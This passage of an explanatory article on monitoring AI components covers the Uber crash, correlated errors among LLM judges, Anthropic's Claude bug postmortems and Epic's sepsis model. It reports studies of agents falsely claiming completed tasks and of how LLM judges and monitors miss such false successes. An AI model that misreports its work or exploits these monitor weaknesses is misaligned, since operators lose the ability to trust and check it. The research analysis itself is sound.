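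The stopping-distance rule has a similar weakness, because a monitor needs some source of information about the obstacle. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of safe driving decisions, sets minimum distances between vehicles, but Fu and colleagues point out that it assumes perception detects every road user perfectly. If perception misses a pedestrian, the car can drive straight at her without violating the rule.

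On March 18, 2018, a test car that belonged to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019. The driving software was running throughout and had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it repeatedly changed its classification:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted position or response |
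|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Outside the car's path |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the path; the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the path; the software recognised the danger |

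Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions to predict where she was going. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, often a stationary one, although she was steadily crossing the road. The designers had also not planned for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to reduce false alarms, so the car did not brake at once when the software finally detected the danger. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

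A Simplex monitor could also have failed if it had used the same perception. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, close to the 20 metres per second of the braking example, so a monitor would have had to start the switch about 47 metres, or 2.3 seconds, before the impact. At that moment the software still predicted that Herzberg would be outside the car's path. A monitor that relied on this prediction would not have triggered braking, even if it had calculated the braking distance correctly.

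The car was about 24 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. Even without the one-second delay, a monitor reacting at that point would have slowed the car only to about 34 mph by impact, assuming the same half-second switch and braking as in the example.

A consistency check might have helped. If an object's classification changes from vehicle to something else and back several times in three seconds, perception is probably in error, and a cautious rule might slow the car until the classification settles. This would work even if the right classification were unknown. But the rule would probably also slow the car for bushes and plastic bags, and false alarms of that sort were the reason for Uber's delay.

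The car had a more independent check, Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it while its software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active and varied how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was evaluating its own product, so these results may be too favorable. Still, its system was simpler and used separate sensors and software, so it could have been right when Uber's perception was wrong.

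### What the car industry's standards ask

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, deals with malfunctions, such as random hardware faults and software bugs. A perception system can misclassify a pedestrian without either. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers this gap under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses hazards caused by a function performing too poorly for the situation or by foreseeable misuse. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep watching for new hazards once vehicles are on the road.

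Fu and colleagues, who used an earlier edition, take it to mean that an automated driving system has to monitor its own performance limits even when nothing is broken. Their design compares the weather, light, speed and road type with the conditions engineers built the system for. If the car leaves those conditions, the design restricts the use of components such as neural networks. The check covers only the driving conditions, so a network can still make mistakes in good weather on a familiar road.

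ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance specific to AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers should derive safety requirements for the AI component, consider architectural measures such as redundancy and monitoring when the component can't meet those requirements alone, and plan measures for use during operation. It is a publicly available specification, not yet a full international standard. Both documents leave developers to choose their monitors and justify the choice with evidence.

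### Rules for language-model agents

Agents built on language models have no braking distance, but their developers can still check outputs against rules. Suppose a shop's agent replies to a customer that it has refunded €40 for order 7731. The shop could run these checks:

| Check | Example of a fault it catches | Example of a fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema: each field is present and has the right type | The amount is the word "forty" | The refund is for someone else's order |
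| Business rule: no refund exceeds the price paid | A refund of €400 on a €40 order | A refund to a customer who isn't entitled to one |
| Database state: the records match the agent's report | The agent reported a refund that never happened | A refund that the shop's policy forbids |

A schema describes the form that data must take. Checking output against a schema is quick and worthwhile because it stops malformed output from reaching other programs, but it is a very weak test. In the assistant that Wu studied, an error message entered the database as a "theme". A schema that required only text would have accepted the message, because themes and error messages are both text.

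The comparison with the database is stronger because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work, which can include steps it never took. The comparison should also cover more than the record that was expected to change. If a program saves the relevant records before the agent starts and lists every change afterwards, it can confirm that a refund went through and also find that the agent deleted an address without being asked. When developers test an agent, they can compare the final database with one they know to be right. In live use they usually have no such copy, so they can check only that the changes are permitted and match the agent's report.

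For agents that write code, the usual acceptance test is a set of software tests. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, studied what such tests miss when the task concerns security. They gave 150 tasks in the Python language to seven agent frameworks, all running the small model GPT-4o-mini. Some tasks asked for a secure version of an insecure piece of code, and others for a repair to a real vulnerability. After dropping 20 runs with no valid output, they had 1,030 traces, or records of one framework's work on one task. They then checked each patch, the code that the agent had produced, in four steps:

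1. The code had to parse without syntax errors.
2. It had to pass the available functional checks: its imports had to resolve, its structure had to be correct, and it had to pass any tests associated with the task.
3. Bandit, a program that searches Python code for insecure patterns, looked for serious weaknesses.
4. A scoring formula estimated how easily an attacker could exploit the code, for example because input from a user could reach a dangerous command.

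The team counted a patch as a possible silent failure if it passed the first two steps and failed either of the others. Manual review confirmed 170 of the 252 possible failures and rejected 82. The vulnerability was clear in 131 of the confirmed cases, and in the other 39 the agent had made a relevant but incomplete attempt at a defence.

The 170 patches had passed a syntax check and whatever functional tests were available, but not a security check. In one example, the agent had to repair code that built a shell command from outside input, which let an attacker add their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs.

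Bai and colleagues argue that better test coverage alone is unlikely to eliminate such failures, because functional tests measure whether code does what it should, not whether an attacker can abuse it. This seems too pessimistic for the shell example, where a test that sent in a short malicious command could have exposed the flaw, though someone would have had to think of it. Their argument is stronger for the 52 cases in which the agent introduced a new vulnerability, because many of those were in configuration files and other unrequested extras that tests were unlikely to cover.

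The 170 cases amount to 16.5% of the traces, but this isn't an estimate of how often coding agents fail silently. The researchers chose many of the tasks to explore particular types of failure, and the model was already old and small when the study appeared. The count also leaves out any security weakness that neither Bandit nor the scoring formula flagged, and every failure unrelated to security.

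About two thirds of the security checks' alarms in the study were real, a much higher share than for the monitors for rare errors discussed earlier, though the tasks were all ones in which a vulnerability was likely. The most common failure (42 cases) was a dangerous function that the agent had left in place, which a rule forbidding the function can easily catch. The next largest group of failures from the original task (36 cases) was defences that an attacker could get around. For instance, one agent tried to keep users inside a permitted folder by comparing file paths as plain text. A rule that only required the code to contain a path check would have accepted it.

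## A second model as the checker

Someone reading that agent's code would have had a good chance of noticing that its path check didn't work. A second language model can also read the code, and nobody has to write a rule for it first. Some developers use voting, in which several models do the same task and the system takes the most common answer. An ensemble also runs several models but may average their scores instead. A language-model judge reads another model's output and decides whether it is right. These methods help only if the second model tends to be right when the first is wrong.

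### Two checkers that each miss 10%

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong outputs. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 10% of the errors that the first one missed, so the pair misses 1%. Let p be each checker's miss rate and φ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same errors. The share of errors that both miss is:

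$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+\phi\,p(1-p)$$

| Correlation φ | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If the inspection model missed 36 of the 360 defective parts an hour, adding a second model with the same miss rate and independent errors would reduce the number that get through to fewer than 4. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.4, about 17 would still get through.

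A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker independently flags 5% of good parts, and the gate stops a part whenever either one flags it, the gate stops almost 10% of good parts. A majority vote among three models avoids this. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the vote fails whenever two of the three make the same mistake.

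Some faults push the correlation close to 1, whichever models are used. A second model that reads photographs from the smeared lens will miss the same 360 defects. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes a component and its checker fail together. A second camera would help with the lens but not with the shifted labels, which go wrong after the model has finished.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

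Long before language models, engineers hoped that separately written programs would make independent errors. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's answer. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control system used two versions and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the 241 results from each test with those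 of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 test in 100. If failures at these rates had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of this task. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers checked for only one of the two. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem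 are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment covered one problem, and they concluded that voting may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli raise a stronger objection in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for software that has to be extremely reliable, because failures that coincide once in a billion runs would take billions of runs to observe.

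Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, whereas about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them can be enormous, while the smallest circle containing them is only as wide as the distance between the two outermost points.

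Voting still helped. Across all groups of three programs, the average was 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the method, but one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. Leaving it out would have cut the single-program average to about 173 without voting. Voting does protect against a bad program when nobody knows which one it is. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. In those 419 cases, at least two of the three programs were wrong, so voting couldn't correct them.

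### Mistakes that language models share

For language models, the largest measurement is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. They did this for every pair of models on two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
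|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, because one wrong option is usually more tempting than the others. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are also counted as sharing an error. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. But the cause hardly matters to an operator whose checker accepts a wrong answer.

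Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more often on their errors, so choosing a checker from another company probably helps a little. But more accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A more accurate checker makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are likely to be mistakes the component also makes.

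Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{observed}}-c_{\text{expected}}}{1-c_{\text{expected}}}$$

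On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of the questions. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and full agreement. The full version of κ also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Across 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with their accuracy.

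Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without reference answers, to questions from a set of 8,707. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after they controlled for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice form of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

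Shared errors explain much of this. A judge with no reference answer has to rely on the answer it would have given, so it accepts wrong answers that match its own and marks down right answers to questions it would have got wrong. Kim and colleagues observed both effects when they used one model's answers as the key for the others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones.

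Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The vote sometimes missed the right answer because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### How many votes a panel is worth

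A panel of judges with correlated errors contains less evidence than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

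The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, and on two similar sets of questions the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because an operator can't know which judge is best without checking answers. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456.

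Many of Kohli's questions had divided the 100 people who labelled each one, and the majority view counted as right, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Ambiguity can't explain all of them, since the correlation was 0.44 on RewardBench, where the questions have fixed right answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for a different panel, in which ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

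Disagreement within a panel can still serve as an alarm. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, on 319 pairs, they were right 90.9% of the time. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Sending every disputed pair to a person would catch about 90% of the majority's errors, but the person would also have to review about 60% of its right answers. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 1 in 11 unanimous verdicts was wrong, compared with about 1 in 5,000 if the judges had been independent.

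### False success in language-model agents

The most useful judge for an agent would read the record of a run and decide whether the agent had done the job. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested how well judges detect false success, Advani's term for when an agent reports that it has finished a task but the state of the system shows that it hasn't. The shop's agent did this when it announced a €40 refund and never made it.

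The runs came from two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents deal with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and a program checks the final state of the database. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight recent models, and 1,730 of those runs had failed. He sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases, such as "has been processed" for a false success and "I cannot" for an honest failure. He counted messages with both or neither as ambiguous. A human check of 200 runs matched these labels 91.5% of the time.

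In AppWorld, agents write code to do chores in apps for email, payments, shopping and so on. An agent can record "success" or "fail" in a database when it stops, so Advani didn't need to interpret the agent's wording. He kept 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded one or the other, and used only the two agent designs that ever recorded "fail".

| Setting | Failed runs | Share that were false successes |
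|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% |

The figure is low for telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state independently, as a real one might look at a phone and see that it still has no signal. Advani suggests that such checks suppress false success, but treats this as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain with such a check, has 15 false successes, and differs from the other two domains in other ways, such as its troubleshooting tasks.

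The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely between models. On tau2-bench, it was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning first. In Qwen3-Max-Thinking's false successes, that reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of a check of whether it had.

Advani then gave five judge models a sample of about 300 tau2-bench runs. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. He tried five prompts, including one with a checklist and one that hid everything the agent had written. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's full task specification, with the list of actions the agent was supposed to take.

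He compared them with much simpler detectors. These count the words and word pairs in a run, or the program calls on AppWorld, and learn from labelled runs which ones go with false success. The AUROCs below come from tests on tasks that were not in the detectors' training data:

| Monitor | tau2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge and prompt | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Counts with logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.92 |
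| Counts with decision trees | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| DeBERTa, a small language model trained for the task | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Many of the judges had AUROCs close to 0.5 on tau2-bench. A detector took about a millisecond per run, while a judge took about four seconds.

Advani also reports that if people review 10% of runs, the detector finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs for the detector but about 45% for the judge. When 45% of runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of runs can't find more than about 22% of them. The higher share also inflates the judge's precision, which was 58%. If false successes made up 7% of its runs, only about 11% of its alarms would be real, compared with 50% for the detector. The detector still comes out far ahead, but the claim that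 it finds four to eight times as many false successes isn't based on a like-for-like comparison.

### Why the judges failed

Advani's explanation for the tau2-bench results is that the judges treated confident wording as evidence of success. In pairs of failed runs where one agent claimed success and the other admitted failure, the judge rated the one that admitted failure as more likely to have failed 70% to 82% of the time.

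But wording can't be the full explanation. The best AUROC rose only to 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's last message, and it was 0.61 when he removed everything the agent had written. Judges that had the full specification reached 0.63 at most. Advani concludes that they had enough information and failed to use it. That seems fair for the runs he tested, but those judges could also read the agent's confident last message. He didn't test a judge that had the list of correct actions without the last message.

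The AppWorld result is much weaker evidence against judges. The judges saw only a list of calls, such as one that reads a shopping cart, without the replies. More importantly, all 200 runs in that test had failed, so a perfect judge would have marked every one as a failure and, with equal confidence each time, scored 0.5. The detector's 0.95 has the same limitation. It measures how well the detector separates agents that recorded "success" from agents that recorded "fail", which an operator can read in the database. The operator needs to know whether a recorded success is real, and the test could not show whether the detector can tell, because it contained no real successes.

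The tau2-bench test did compare false successes with real ones. Advani selected the false successes by their wording, but not the real ones, so a detector that counts words may have had an unfair advantage. He checked for this in two ways. Removing the 30 most important words and phrases hardly changed the result, and leaving out the last message lowered the AUROC only from 0.93 to 0.92. In both checks, though, the same tasks could appear in training and testing.

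The detectors also transfer poorly between domains. Those trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, had an average AUROC of 0.70 at best. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the AUROC recovered to 0.83. In a small test, Advani had a model rewrite the last messages of 50 honest failures to claim success. This made the runs false successes by his definition, but the detector detected only 10 of them.

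This is one workshop paper by one author, and its models are old. The AppWorld runs came from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, and newer judges might do better than the five he used, so the study doesn't establish the best that judges in general can do. It is good evidence that a judge with only a transcript can do very badly at this task, and that an operator should test a judge on labelled runs before relying on it.

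### What a judge needs to see

Judges do much better on some other tasks. On RewardBench, where a judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, the best of Kohli's nine judges was right 95.5% of the time and the panel 92.7%. Advani's test included several of the same models or closely related ones.

One difference is that RewardBench asks the judge to pick the better of two answers, so it can compare them directly. A sentence saying that a refund was issued reads the same whether or not the refund exists, so the judge needs other evidence to check it. A judge that has only the transcript has less information than a program that can read the database.

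A reference answer can make the judge's task easier. If the judge is given the right furnace temperature, 480 °C, it only has to decide whether "heat it to 480 degrees" means the same thing, even if it would have answered 540 °C itself. But Advani's judges did badly even with a list of the correct actions, so a reference isn't always enough. Comparing a long record with a list is harder than comparing two temperatures. Kim and colleagues recommend checking a judge against known right answers separately for each model it marks.

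Tools let a judge obtain evidence that doesn't depend on its own reading. For the code with the faulty path check, it could request a file outside the permitted folder and see what came back. Even if the judge had misread the check as sound, as the first model did, it could correct that mistake by running a test that exposed the flaw.

The judge could look up order 7731 to check the refund, but a plain database query can do that too. Advani likewise expects that large improvements will require direct comparison with the state of the system, not better reading of the text. A judge is more useful for checking what a query can't, such as whether the agent gave the customer the right reason for refusing a refund.

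## Known-answer tests, later outcomes and user reports

A database query can show whether the shop made the refund, because the right answer is already on record. Most outputs have no such record when the component produces them. An operator can still learn how often these outputs are right by testing the component on inputs with known answers, checking a random sample of them, waiting to see the outcome, or listening to people who notice mistakes.

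### Known answers on a live line

For a known-answer test, the factory could send the inspection model a stored photograph of a cracked part once a minute and check that the label comes back "defective". It could also put a real cracked part on the belt, with a mark underneath so that a worker can remove it after the gate. The two tests cover different stretches of the service:

| Fault | Stored photograph, reply read from the model | Marked part on the belt |
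|---|---|---|
| Smeared lens | Missed | Found with the first part |
| New supplier | Missed, unless the photograph shows one of the new parts | Missed, unless the part comes from the new supplier |
| Shifted labels | Missed | Found, because the gate lets the marked part through |

The stored photograph bypasses the camera and the gate, so it tests only the model. The model would pass this test even with the smeared lens and the shifted labels.

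Testing the model on defective parts from the new supplier would expose the third fault fairly quickly. If the model misses one defect in five, the chance that it catches 14 in a row is 0.8^14, or about 4%. At one test part a minute, the factory would have about a 96% chance of seeing a miss within 14 minutes, whereas counting flags took over an hour. But someone has to find defective parts from that supplier, and those parts won't include kinds of crack that nobody has seen yet. A real model also misses some defects when it is working properly, so the factory would have to count misses rather than react to the first.

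### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and offers them through its own service and those of Amazon and Google. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

| Bug | Start | Effect | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | September 4 |
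| Corrupted output | August 25 | Servers sometimes favoured tokens that didn't fit, such as Thai characters in an English answer | September 2 |
| Token selection | August 25 or 26 | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration | September 4 |

The routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

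If each test has an independent chance p of exposing a fault, n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p) to the power n. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, an engineer needs:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to Anthropic, so many affected answers may have looked normal. The post doesn't give the share that were visibly wrong, and the one in ten below is only an illustration:

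| Requests affected | Tests needed if every affected answer is visibly wrong | Tests needed if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 373 | about 3,700 |
| 16% | 18 | 186 |

An automated program could easily send 3,700 questions a day. But the formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of reaching a bad server, and Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later requests in the exchange tended to go there too. If an engineer sends 370 tests as 37 conversations of 10 questions, and each conversation stays on the server it reaches first, there are only 37 independent chances, not 370. The probability of hitting a 0.8% fault at least once is then about 26%. Each test should therefore start a new conversation.

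Stickiness also concentrated the damage on some users. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some of them got a long run of poor answers, while others noticed nothing.

### Why the evaluations missed them

A test can trigger the fault without revealing it. If a healthy model gets 1% of the test questions wrong, 3,700 tests will produce about 37 wrong answers even without the fault, so one more caused by the fault would not stand out.

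This problem is much worse for benchmarks. Suppose a healthy model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right. Chance typically moves that score by about 1.3 percentage points, and a bug that ruined 0.8% of all answers would lower it by only 0.6. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which didn't capture what users were reporting. It has since developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken implementations more reliably. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process to catch corrupted output. Like the scale on the inspection line, this test covers few kinds of error, but a healthy system should almost never fail it.

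The token-selection bug was hard to reproduce even for engineers who were looking for it. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed with unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had also been hiding the bug. The engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

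Test questions also have to take the same route as users' requests. The routing fault occurred before requests reached the servers, so a question sent directly to a correctly configured server could not have revealed it. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, partly to catch errors like this one.

Faults that return an error are much easier to find. On June 16, 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and the company announced an investigation at 17:29, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). The routing bug lasted 30 days before its first repair. The comparison is slightly unfair because the June fault affected over ten times the share of requests that the routing bug did at first. But the routing bug continued for six more days after the change that raised its share of requests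 to 16%.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months after that promise, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) described three more problems:

- **March 4 to April 7:** Claude Code used medium instead of high reasoning effort by default, which made it faster but less capable.
- **March 26 to April 10:** A change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, deleted it again on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
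- **April 16 to 20:** A new instruction told Claude to keep its text short, which made its code worse.

In the first case, Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. The company judged the gain in speed worth it, but users disagreed. The test results may well have been right, in which case more known-answer tests would not have changed the decision.

The second was a typical silent failure. The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that opened a new session and asked a question would never have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside the company. The deletions left one trace outside the answers by making the service reprocess text it would normally have stored. Anthropic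 believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

The new instruction had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means 3 percentage points, comparing two versions on 1,000 questions each could easily miss it, since chance typically moves the difference by nearly 2 points. Asking both versions the same questions would reduce this random variation.

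It isn't clear whether the monitoring promised in September helped, and the 2026 post doesn't mention it. All three faults were in the product built around the model, while the September bugs were in the servers that run the model. Anthropic writes that it could immediately confirm that those servers were unaffected. Better monitoring may be why, but the company gives no explanation. In both episodes, users noticed the problem before the company's evaluations detected it, so the spring episode is some evidence that production checks on the model don't protect the software around it.

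The company now plans to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the exact version that customers get. Having more staff use the customer version seems especially useful because the experiments hid the second bug.

### Complaints as a signal

Anthropic says it could make the repairs because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. Wu's assistant similarly depended on its owner, since a person noticed about 70% of its silent failures. But in both of Anthropic's episodes, the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

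As an invented example, suppose a service handles a million requests a day and normally gets 200 complaints, varying by about 14 by chance. A bug affects 0.8% of requests, one affected answer in ten is visibly wrong, and one visible error in 100 leads to a complaint. The bug adds 8 complaints a day, too few to notice in the total. If the bug affected 16% of requests, it would add 160 complaints a day, well outside the normal variation.

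The 8 extra complaints would be obvious if the operator knew which server had handled each request. The affected servers handle 8,000 requests a day, which would normally produce 1 or 2 complaints but now produce about 10. Anthropic says it had no clear way to connect the reports to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company didn't at first link them to that day's routing change.

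Relying on complaints can also lose customers. Fortune (2026) reported that some Claude Code users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that others felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Users who cancel stop sending reports. People can also report only the errors they recognise, so a customer who receives a part with a hairline crack may say nothing until it breaks.

### Random audits

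An operator can find errors that nobody has complained about by having a person check randomly chosen outputs. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n outputs are all correct is (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 outputs. If the person finds no errors in 299 outputs, the operator can therefore exclude an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

The rule of three gives nearly the same result without a calculator. After n clean samples, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% or higher therefore takes about 3,000 clean samples. If the auditor finds one error, ruling out a rate of 1% or higher takes 473 samples in total.

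These figures assume that the auditor is always right. An auditor who misses half the errors can rule out only error rates of 2% or more after 299 clean samples. The limit also applies only to the period the samples came from. If the factory spreads 299 checks over a month, a clean result is little evidence that the lens didn't get dirty this morning.

On the inspection line, a random audit is a poor way to find missed defects because they are rare. About 1 in 500 of the new supplier's parts labelled "good" is defective, so an inspector would have to examine about 1,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding one, whereas 14 marked parts gave the same chance. The audit's great advantage is that it can find kinds of defect that nobody thought to put on the belt.

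Auditing a language model's outputs can mean reading private conversations. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to users' exchanges with Claude, particularly those that users haven't reported, and says this made the 2025 bugs harder to investigate. An operator with such a rule mostly sees the exchanges that users complained about, which are not a random sample.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sometimes the right answer becomes known later without a test. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

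In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the Epic sepsis model's scores with what later happened in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The software ran normally, but the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. About one in eight of the hospitalizations with alerts involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

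Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a right answer. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that measure by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that matters less to patients. The Michigan result also came from one hospital system, and other outside tests of this version had AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

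Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, setting the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
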